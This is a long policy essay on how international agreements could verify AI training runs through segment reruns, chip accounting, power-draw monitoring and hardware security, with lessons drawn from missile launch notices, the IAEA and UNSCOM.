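The trusted computers need the company's real parameters, code and data to repeat a segment. This puts all the company's secrets in one place, and the verifier must be able to rely on the result without being able to copy or remove any of them.

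Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply, secure and operate the chips, so that it can trust the result. To prevent leaks, the company would supervise the operators, check that they leave without storage devices, and monitor the outgoing cables. It may also enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Harack and colleagues instead describe a facility that the parties build, maintain and secure together, with neither side able to see the data inside.

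For each chosen segment, the computers first confirm that the files match the commitment. They then load the starting parameters, train on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compare the result with the parameters recorded at the end of the segment. They can also count the operations in the segment, estimate the total for the run, and compare it with the figure in the notice. Finally, they release a pass or a fail.

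The verifier may want to keep some of its tests secret so that the company can't prepare for them. The limit on what leaves the room would protect the company. Sixty pass-or-fail answers contain 60 bits of information, while a terabyte of parameters contains 8 trillion. Engineers have used the same principle in information barriers for checking nuclear warheads.

A rerun shows that the declared code produced the declared model, but not that the model is harmless or that the code contains no forbidden technique. The trusted computers could also run agreed tests for these. Baker and colleagues note that people or AI systems could examine the model more flexibly, but that using people makes secrets harder to protect.

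Where to put the data centre is partly a political question. If it were in China, the American company would have to send its newest model to its rival's territory, and if it were at the company's own site, the Chinese verifier would have to trust chips kept in an American building. A third country could host it instead. This may be the easiest job in the scheme for a neutral party, because the host would need good policing but wouldn't need to know anything about AI.

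### Why honest reruns differ

Repeating a segment honestly doesn't usually give exactly the same parameters, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

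A large run splits its sums over thousands of chips, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of chips. A rerun on 1,000 chips would add many numbers in a different order from the original run on 16,000, so the results can differ slightly. These differences can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last one, which is a reason to keep segments short.

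A Chinese verifier might not trust chips designed in the United States, since a hidden function could falsify the rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware, but results from two different makes of chip would probably match less closely.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the repeated segment ends from the recorded end, relative to how far the segment moved the parameters:

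difference = ‖repeated end − recorded end‖ / ‖recorded end − recorded start‖,

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of parameters. The verifier repeats segments of an honest run of its own to see how large the difference normally gets, and sets the tolerance accordingly.

A generous tolerance leaves room for small cheats, while a strict one leads to false accusations against honest companies. If an honest segment failed once in every thousand reruns, 60 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 6% of honest runs. A false alarm could do real damage between governments that already suspect each other, so the verifier should repeat a failed segment before accusing anyone.

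Another approach is to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that finished models can give bit-for-bit identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this even when the batch size changes, apparently with little loss of speed. The verifier would still need identical chips, or a program that imitates them. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips would take around 10,000 times the original computation, which would be practical only for very small checks.

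### Work that nobody declared

If all 60 segments pass, the verifier can be fairly sure that the company did the work it declared. But the company could have trained a second model at the same time, which rerunning the first would not reveal.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem. The verifier has to rule it out in both known and unknown data centres. A determined cheater will target whichever part of the system is easiest to fool, so even excellent reruns are of little use unless someone also counts the chips.

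In known data centres, the verifier can use chip accounting. The company declares how many chips it has and what each one did. The verifier checks these declarations and works out whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited run. Suppose the site with the 66-day run has 20,000 H100s and the run uses 16,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, the other 4,000 could do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 66 days. That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the verifier can't ignore them.

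The verifier has to know how fast the chips could have worked as well as how many there were. At 30% utilisation, which is still in the normal range, the same declared run would take 88 days. But if the chips could have reached 40%, the run could have finished 22 days sooner, leaving time for another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier would therefore need its own estimate of how long the declared work should have taken, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. They suggest comparing the declared work with power readings, since hidden work would make the declared work look unusually slow or use unexplained electricity. Even so, they think chip accounting suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share will matter more as algorithms improve.

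An agreement could also make the spare chips less useful for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting them in groups (of 128, for example) with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the volume of data that chips exchange during a large training run. This setup would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. MIRI would go further and have manufacturers build chips that can only run finished models.

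Finding hidden data centres requires different methods. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to trace, and one estimate is that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

People working on a secret training run may also reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would involve many potential whistleblowers, though AI may reduce the number of engineers needed.

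### Watching the power supply

A power meter is most useful for chips that the company says are only answering customers' questions. During training, a large cluster alternates about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and its power use rises and falls in step. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They also tried eight ways of disguising training. Over a day of monitoring, the meter still caught at least 87% of runs with the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute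 needed to train an equally good model by between 93% and 267%. But none of the power data came from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary work, the software found all of them, typically after three seconds. Earlier systems, which had learned from examples of training, detected as little as 43% of some disguised work.

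Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate the 4,000 spare chips in the example would set off about 450 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave something out, the software raises constant alarms, which the verifier will notice, but if the operator tampers with them, the software may raise no alarm when it should. Kimpson did not test the software against an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool it.

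The verifier can't use a meter to identify which model a cluster is training, so it would still need reruns and chip accounting for the 16,000 chips that are supposed to be training.

### Chips that report on themselves

An AI chip could in principle do much of this checking itself. Many leading chips already have features for confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried using such features to test a model confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

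Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a determined government, partly because manufacturers put speed ahead of security. In 2024, Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and its competitor AMD's security features of this kind. Designers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing features, but they expect new ones to take several years to reach a large share of chips.

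Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the security in a separate processor next to the AI chip. This processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In one version, an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The separate processor could be simpler than an AI chip and therefore easier to secure, and some versions would fit existing hardware.

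The processor could also block anything that breaks the rules. It would then be enforcing the rules as well as verifying compliance, and a government might fear that a rival could switch off its computers in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A government that wanted only to confirm notices could leave this feature out.

Harack and colleagues describe two designs in which a shared data centre would check commitments produced by either the chips' confidential computing features or network taps. They suggest using both at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems. Baker and colleagues extend this to six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with reruns, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is supposed to be able to detect violations on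 its own. Using several layers seems sensible because so many of the technical ones are unproven, but the company would have to accept more equipment and more visitors.

### What researchers have built

The most advanced working system for checking training, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), was built to make scientific research more trustworthy, not to verify treaties. It fingerprints the model and its data at every training step and links the fingerprints into a signed chain. While training is still running, the software repeats a random 1% of the steps. By the sampling formula, these repeats alone would have about a 95% chance of catching a company that falsified 300 steps.

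Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If the same slowdown applied to the 66-day run, the run would take up to 12 or 13 days longer. The system caught nearly every training data substitution that was large enough to meaningfully affect the model.

This method doesn't need a trusted data centre, because the reruns take place on the company's own chips. But the verifier has to trust that the company hasn't tampered with the sealed program that supervises them. That trust may be reasonable for a scientific competition, but a state has far greater resources to attack such a program. Combining the fingerprints with reruns in a jointly guarded data centre would fit an agreement between rivals better.

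The *SciCheck* tests were much smaller, with models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Nguyen and colleagues' system wrongly rejected 0% to 4.4% of honest runs. Most of its accuracy came from the reruns, since a forger who copied genuine statistics could fool every statistical test the team tried. Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a complete model for comparison. That would be impractical for a 66-day run, but the reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and should be easier to scale up.

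*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar method to cases where a company pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer chooses part of the work, and a protected area of a processor checks the stored hashes and repeats only that part.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the reruns. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), these proofs can already certify each training step and be combined into one certificate for a whole run. This would remove the need for a shared data centre, but the proofs are very slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the 66-day run is 40,000 times larger.

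Cankaya and colleagues have designed their network taps but not yet built them. They have simulated part of the device in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Dedicated hardware already does similar work at that speed, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

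### How soon

Estimates for a complete system are longer. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips could take as little as several months of focused work, but their forecast for rules on data-centre computing as a whole assumes five years of serious effort. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one form of FlexHEG could be ready for existing chips in less than two years, but that most of the methods it surveyed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect the technical layers to remain evadable until researchers have made substantial progress and outside experts have tried hard to break them.

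These estimates all assume money and political support. They also refer to different stages of development, and a demonstration device on one server would need much more work before a government would trust it with its security. Checking one declared run in a single building should be possible sooner than accounting for every AI chip in a country, because it needs fewer devices and the company has a reason to cooperate.

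Until the technology is ready, governments could partly make up for its absence with physical access. Inspectors could start counting chips, installing cameras and interviewing staff almost immediately, using methods familiar from arms control. But the company would have to let more people into its buildings and rely more on their discretion to keep its secrets.

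## Missile launch notices relayed by Austria

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that seemed to be heading for Moscow and reportedly identified it as an American missile fired from a submarine. Russian forces went on alert, and officials readied the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a nuclear strike. The Russians soon worked out that the rocket was Norwegian and carried scientific instruments. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Russia's foreign ministry had not forwarded the notice to the people who needed it, according to *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023).

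Better verification would not have prevented this alarm. The notice was accurate but had not reached the radar operators.

The Hague Code of Conduct, which 93 states adopted in November 2002, commits subscribing states to announce launches of ballistic missiles and of space rockets, which use much the same technology. Austria's foreign ministry relays the announcements but does not check them. Austria belongs to no military alliance, and its role is the closest precedent for a neutral state that passes on notices of training runs. The Code is a political promise, not a binding treaty, and has no inspections or penalties, according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*.

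### How a notice travels

*The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Peitl, 2016), an account from the Austrian foreign ministry, lists four items in a notice under the Code: the general class of missile or rocket, the period in which the launch may happen, the launch area and the planned direction. France, for example, might announce a submarine-launched missile that would fly west from part of the Atlantic between two dates. It would not have to name the model, describe the payload or say where the missile should land.

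The sender uploads the notice to a restricted website that Austria manages, and every other subscribing government can read it immediately. Governments must keep what they read there confidential. The Code sets no deadline for notices and only encourages states to send them as early as possible.

Each state also promises to submit an annual declaration that outlines its missile and space policies and gives the number and class of its launches in the previous year. The declaration is a poor check on the notices, because the same government writes both and bases its count on the launches it announced. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that only about a third of states sent declarations in 2005, but that the share rose to more than two thirds within a few years, partly because of a simplified form for countries with no missiles. The closest thing to an inspection is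 a voluntary visit to a launch site, which Norway, Japan and France have all hosted.

Austria's other duties are mostly clerical. It receives applications to join, tells the other members about them and hosts the annual meeting. Promoting the Code is mainly the job of the rotating chair, a position Jordan took over in May 2026, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). Members pay no fees.

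### Who stays outside

The Code now has 145 subscribing states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and, since 2016, India. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not joined, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). These absences matter because some of these states launch many missiles. In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. North Korea fired more than 25 in roughly the first five months of 2026, according to the *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (European Union, 2026).

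China has also avoided a notification agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may fear telling American intelligence when to watch, drawing attention to how often it tests, or encouraging the United States to take more risks in East Asia. The first fear would also apply to an AI developer that doesn't want a rival to know when its training run starts.

China sometimes gives notice of launches voluntarily. In September 2024, it reportedly notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before its first test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific since 1980. French Polynesia complained that it had received no notice.

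In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. The US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours beforehand and contained too little detail, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). On 11 August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches. China's ambassador dismissed their statement as political. He said China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not oblige it to send more.

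### Missing notices

Because of the confidentiality rule, there is no public count of notices, so outsiders can't calculate what share of launches states announce. They know about the largest lapses mainly because officials talked to reporters.

The United States sent no launch notices through the Code in its early years. It had said it would start once a separate system with Russia was operating, but that system never began operating. Russia sent notices from 2004 but stopped on 1 January 2008 without a public announcement. Foreign officials cited in Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* said Russia was unhappy that some members were not sending notices and that the other members had rejected its proposal to make the reporting duties more optional. Austria could only keep the website open for the states that still used it.

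In May 2010 the United States reportedly told the Code's secretariat in a confidential letter that it would announce most of its launches. It began doing so the following month, hoping that Russia would resume its own notices. Alberque and colleagues say that nobody can now judge either country's compliance from public sources. Maitre and Meyzonnade, by contrast, report that notices of long-range tests and satellite launches have become general practice. Their study is part of an EU-funded project to promote the Code, though they may also know more than they can publish.

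States also disagree about what they have to announce. Some leave out missiles with a range below 500 kilometres, and states differ on whether to announce sounding rockets, the kind of research rocket that caused the alarm in 1995. Members discussed definitions again in 2022 but did not agree, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The Code doesn't cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally launched one that crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later. Advance notice could not have covered an accidental launch, which would need something more like the US-China incident channel.

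### Washington and Moscow without a relay

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other directly of missile launches long before the Code existed. A 1971 agreement covered only missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. On 31 May 1988 the two governments extended the duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

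The sender must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. For a launch from land, the notice must give the precise launch area. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' warning.

These notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. Translators and technical experts staff the centres. The centres also handle notices under other arms agreements, so the staff get regular practice. The US-China hotlines, by contrast, have mostly been for crises, and China has sometimes declined to answer.

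The 1988 agreement could not have prevented the 1995 alarm because Norway wasn't a party to it. It has worked well between the two countries that signed it, and Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it took effect.

Launch notification also seems to have outlasted related arms control treaties. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. That October, Russia's foreign ministry said it was still sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In 2025 the US State Department confirmed that the agreement remained in force independently of New START.

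New START expired on 5 February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices have continued, because neither government has accused the other of stopping. In August, nonproliferation.eu also described the two countries as fulfilling the agreement. Neither account identifies a notice sent after the treaty expired, so the exchange has likely continued, but this is not certain.

An advance notice can prevent a misunderstanding between two powers without restraining either of them. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning could reduce the risk that American officers would mistake the launch for an attack on a NATO country, but it did not protect people in Dnipro.

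### The Russian-Chinese agreement

Russia and China signed their own agreement in October 2009. Russia wanted one because China tests most of its intercontinental missiles towards the north or north-east, in Russia's direction. China must announce launches of missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres if it fires them west, north-west, north or north-east. Russia must do the same for launches to the east, north-east, south or south-east. Both must also announce space launches.

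Each side sends a notice between 30 days and 24 hours before a launch, and another within 48 hours after it. The second notice confirms that the launch has happened, so the recipient doesn't have to keep watching for it. Both sides keep the notices secret.

The agreement also let each country skip the advance notice for one otherwise covered launch in the first five years, and for two a year after that. This may have made the agreement easier for two secretive governments to accept, but it also means a missing notice doesn't prove a violation. In 2020 the two countries extended the agreement until December 2030.

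Limits based on launch direction have become less useful. In 2021 China tested a system that can travel partway around the Earth and could reach Russia even if launched away from it.

### A data centre that never opened

Both direct agreements leave each government to check notices against its own satellite and radar data. Around 2000, governments considered two ways to share that work.

In 1999 Russia proposed an international monitoring centre that would detect launches and tell every member about them. The centre was part of a rival to the Code that also offered members security guarantees. The plan was far more complicated than the Code, and Russia also meant it as an alternative to American missile defences, which made agreement unlikely.

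The other plan got further, and in June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. They would share data from both countries' early-warning systems. The data would at first cover each other's long-range missiles, and later shorter-range ones and more launches by other countries. If another unexplained rocket had appeared on Russian radar, the Russian officers could have asked the Americans in the same room what their satellites showed.

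The two governments then spent years arguing about tax and liability for accidents. President George W. Bush's administration cared more about missile defence, and Russian officials said they would not go ahead while the United States planned to put anti-missile systems in Poland and the Czech Republic. Arms Control Today reported that by early 2008 the Russian government had released the intended site for another use. Talks continued under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

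Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. The history fits this conclusion, though it contains only a handful of cases. The modest agreements also survived partly because they required little to maintain. The data centre would have needed a building, a budget and foreign officers in Moscow, and each gave a reluctant government something to object to.

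### What Austria adds

The United States and Russia can detect a missile when its engines ignite and track it until it lands. If a notice gave the wrong place, date or direction, they would probably find out within minutes of the launch. But in those first minutes, they can't easily tell from satellite data whether a rocket is a test, a civilian launch or the start of an attack. The notice gives them a possible explanation, which they can then check against the rocket's path.

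An attacker could try to exploit this by announcing a test and firing at a real target. Alberque and colleagues raise a similar worry about an agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in the same period and so might let one side combine a test with a surprise attack. The details in a notice limit the risk. The 1988 notices include the planned area of impact, which radar operators can compare with a missile's path. A notice under the Code gives only a direction, so it is easier to write a false one that matches the missile's path for a while.

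Austria's relay therefore adds fairly little for Washington and Moscow, which already have the 1988 agreement, but it is more useful to everyone else. For 145 governments to exchange notices directly, they would need 10,440 separate links. With a relay, each government uploads one notice, and countries without early-warning satellites receive it at the same time as those that have them. Speakers at a workshop in Vienna said that the Code gives its members more specific information than they could find in public sources, according to VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026). The Austrian foreign ministry helped organise the workshop, so the audience was sympathetic to the Code.

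A relay also stops the sender from choosing who gets the warning. In 2024, China could decide which Pacific governments to warn of its launch, whereas a notice from a member of the Code automatically goes to all the other members.

Austria can do this job without being completely impartial. It was one of the 41 governments behind the August statement, which called recent missile testing in the Pacific dangerous. It also belongs to the EU, which condemned Russia's missile attacks on Ukraine at the Code's annual meeting in May. Russia is still a subscriber. These political positions would be a serious problem if Austria had to judge whether Russia had broken the rules. As a relay, Austria has little opportunity to favour anyone, because all subscribers can read the same notice on the same website.

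Austria still can't ensure that a notice reaches the people who need it. If a foreign ministry reads a notice and doesn't pass it on, radar operators won't know about the launch, as happened in 1995. Maitre therefore recommends that governments forward notices to offices that can respond at any hour, such as the risk reduction centres.

### From launches to training runs

The Code's short, standard notice, which every participant receives at once, is the part that would work for AI. A notice of a training run could give its approximate size, country, type of training and expected start month, but omit the exact site and any details of the model's design. A neutral government could relay it much as Austria relays missile launch notices. Each recipient would have to name an office that reads the notices and knows which analysts to call.

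A missile launch exposes a false notice, but AI training has no equivalent event. Satellites can't easily show what a data centre's chips are doing, so a company could announce a run a tenth of the true size, and nothing visible from outside would necessarily contradict it. Governments would need power meters, chip counts or reruns to get a comparable check.

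## The IAEA and UNSCOM as keepers of states' secrets

Austria's foreign ministry passes on missile launch notices without checking them, whereas the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, checks what states declare about their nuclear material. Its inspectors visit plants, take samples and learn things that the state would not want its rivals to know. Since the early 1990s, the agency has also accepted intelligence from some governments about others. An intermediary for training runs might have to both protect the secrets it learns and accept such intelligence, and one task can interfere with the other.

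### From an inventory to a finding

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. North Korea's agreement with the agency, reprinted in *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), is typical. The state keeps accounts of its material and sends the agency an initial report that should list all of it. Inspectors check whether the report is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to check because they have to look for material that the report doesn't list.

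The state keeps separate accounts for each area in which it can measure everything that enters or leaves. The accounts start from the last physical count, and inspectors compare them with a new one:

material unaccounted for = (last count + additions − removals) − new count.

Suppose a plant had 100 kilograms of plutonium at the last count, then received 50 and shipped 30. Its records should show 120. If the new count comes to 119, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

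No measurement is exact, so a small difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal. In a large plant, that difference can hide a significant loss, and chip accounting has the same weakness. The IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. A plant that processed 800 kilograms a year, with an error of 1%, could lose that much without anyone being sure it was missing.

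Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has touched material they have already measured. The traditional seal is a wire loop whose ends meet inside a small metal cap. Inspectors thread the wire through the lid of a container, and the agency keeps a picture of the unique scratches inside the cap. They later cut the wire, take the cap back to Vienna and compare the scratches with the picture. Newer seals send light through a glass fibre and record the time of any break. Cameras watch places such as fuel storage ponds. The agency calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If it loses that continuity because a camera fails or the state shuts inspectors out, it has to measure the material again.

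The agreement also protects the state's secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may not pass on what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, except what its Board of Governors and the responsible staff need. If the state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must study it on the state's premises instead of taking a copy away.

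Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to the Board, which has 35 member governments. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement, or that the agency can't verify that no material has gone to weapons. The second finding doesn't require proof of cheating, so a state can't protect itself simply by hiding the evidence. The Board can send either finding to the UN Security Council.

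### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it took more than six years. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea's initial report of 4 May 1992 listed several plants that the IAEA had not officially known about. One, listed as a "radiochemical laboratory", was actually a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

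Separating plutonium produces radioactive waste, and inspectors took samples of both. The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. One plutonium isotope turns into americium at a known rate, which lets analysts estimate when a sample was separated.

In July 1992 the results began to contradict North Korea's report. The waste and the declared plutonium did not match, which implied that North Korea had both plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times rather than once. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, compared the waste and the plutonium to gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), meaning that two more gloves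 had to exist somewhere. The samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, so the inspectors had little hope of finding it directly. Waste is much harder to hide. According to Blix, each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it. The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. Agency officials had visited one of them that September and seen a one-storey building with military equipment in it. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since covered with earth. At the other site, somebody had buried the store, removed the road and planted trees.

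North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said both were military sites, and it objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection, which the agreement allows when the agency considers the state's information inadequate. The agency had never requested one at an undeclared site. The Board saw the pictures in a closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea to admit the inspectors.

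On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It called the American intelligence fabricated and argued that admitting the inspectors would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States". It expected that opening one military site would lead to a demand for another the next day, and it complained that nobody was inspecting American nuclear bases in South Korea. Blix replied that the doubts had first come from the agency's own samples, and that he couldn't ignore information about where the missing waste might be. He offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites. North Korea later blamed the mismatch on a calculation error by the agency and on waste from an earlier experiment.

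Blix had the stronger argument. Inspectors used the pictures to decide where to look, but had other grounds for looking. His offer also partly addressed the fear of exposure. Still, North Korea couldn't check where the pictures came from or what else the United States hoped to learn, and a hostile government could hardly be expected to take the agency's word for it.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and sent the case to the Security Council, which in May only invited it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the plants but put off access to the suspected waste stores for at least five years. The agency's first attempt to use the special inspection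 procedure, which Fischer calls "very confrontational", at an undeclared site had failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, before access to the waste stores was due, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Why a government would share its intelligence

The American pictures helped the agency, but showing them to the Board also revealed something about American satellites to other governments. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, calls this the disclosure dilemma. A government that knows of a violation may want to expose it, but publishing the evidence can teach the violator how to hide better next time. In the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, and the perpetrators went back to destroy the graves and scatter the remains.

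A government could instead publish its conclusion without the sensitive details. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson explain that this often fails because other states can't follow up a bare accusation, and they have reason to doubt it when the accuser would gain from being believed. The government could show the details to its close allies, but those are usually not the states it needs to persuade, so it often stays silent. In 1978, for example, the United States kept to itself clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

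An international organisation that is good at keeping secrets can let states use sensitive evidence without making it public. It receives the evidence, has its own experts assess it, and publishes the conclusion without the details. To do this, it needs secure storage, rules about who may see what, and penalties for leaks. It also needs a reputation for impartial technical work, or nobody will believe its conclusions.

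An intermediary's security doesn't have to be perfect. One official said members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The protection was still useful because it kept out almost everyone else. A government will share information if the expected benefit of exposing a violation exceeds the remaining risk.

Carnegie and Carson's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) uses new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known proliferation cases. It reports that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, says the change began in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Until then, the agency had mainly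 checked what states reported about themselves.

The theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the agency gained other tools in the same decade. It began taking swabs to detect traces of undeclared work, and from 1997 many states agreed to give inspectors wider access. The Cold War had also just ended, which changed several governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

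Confidentiality also gives influence to the governments with the most intelligence, because they choose what to hand over and so partly choose whom the agency investigates. The United States shares the most, and the review notes that the agency has looked harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. That comparison isn't quite fair, since Pakistan never joined the NPT and the agency has far fewer rights there, but the general worry is justified. An intermediary for AI that relied on American intelligence would probably learn a lot about hidden Chinese data centres and very little about American ones.

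Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification, though risky for both the intelligence services and the inspectors. In Iraq, the inspectors turned out to risk more than a leak.

### UNSCOM and the listening devices

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq hid as much as it could, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on governments, especially the United States, for staff, equipment and information.

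On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe, citing sources in the office of the UN secretary-general, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work for its own spying. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials first acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of the search for weapons. They denied that the United States and the inspectors had worked together to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The administration then confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services.

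This first operation was at least connected to UNSCOM's task, because the same security services were hiding the weapons. The Clinton administration said it had acted only in cooperation with the inspectors. On 2 March, however, Gellman (1999) described a second operation that UNSCOM had neither authorised nor known about. For three years, American intelligence services had put their own agents and equipment into the inspection teams to listen to Iraqi military conversations that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Technicians who installed and ran equipment for the inspectors hid antennas in it that picked up microwave transmissions between commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

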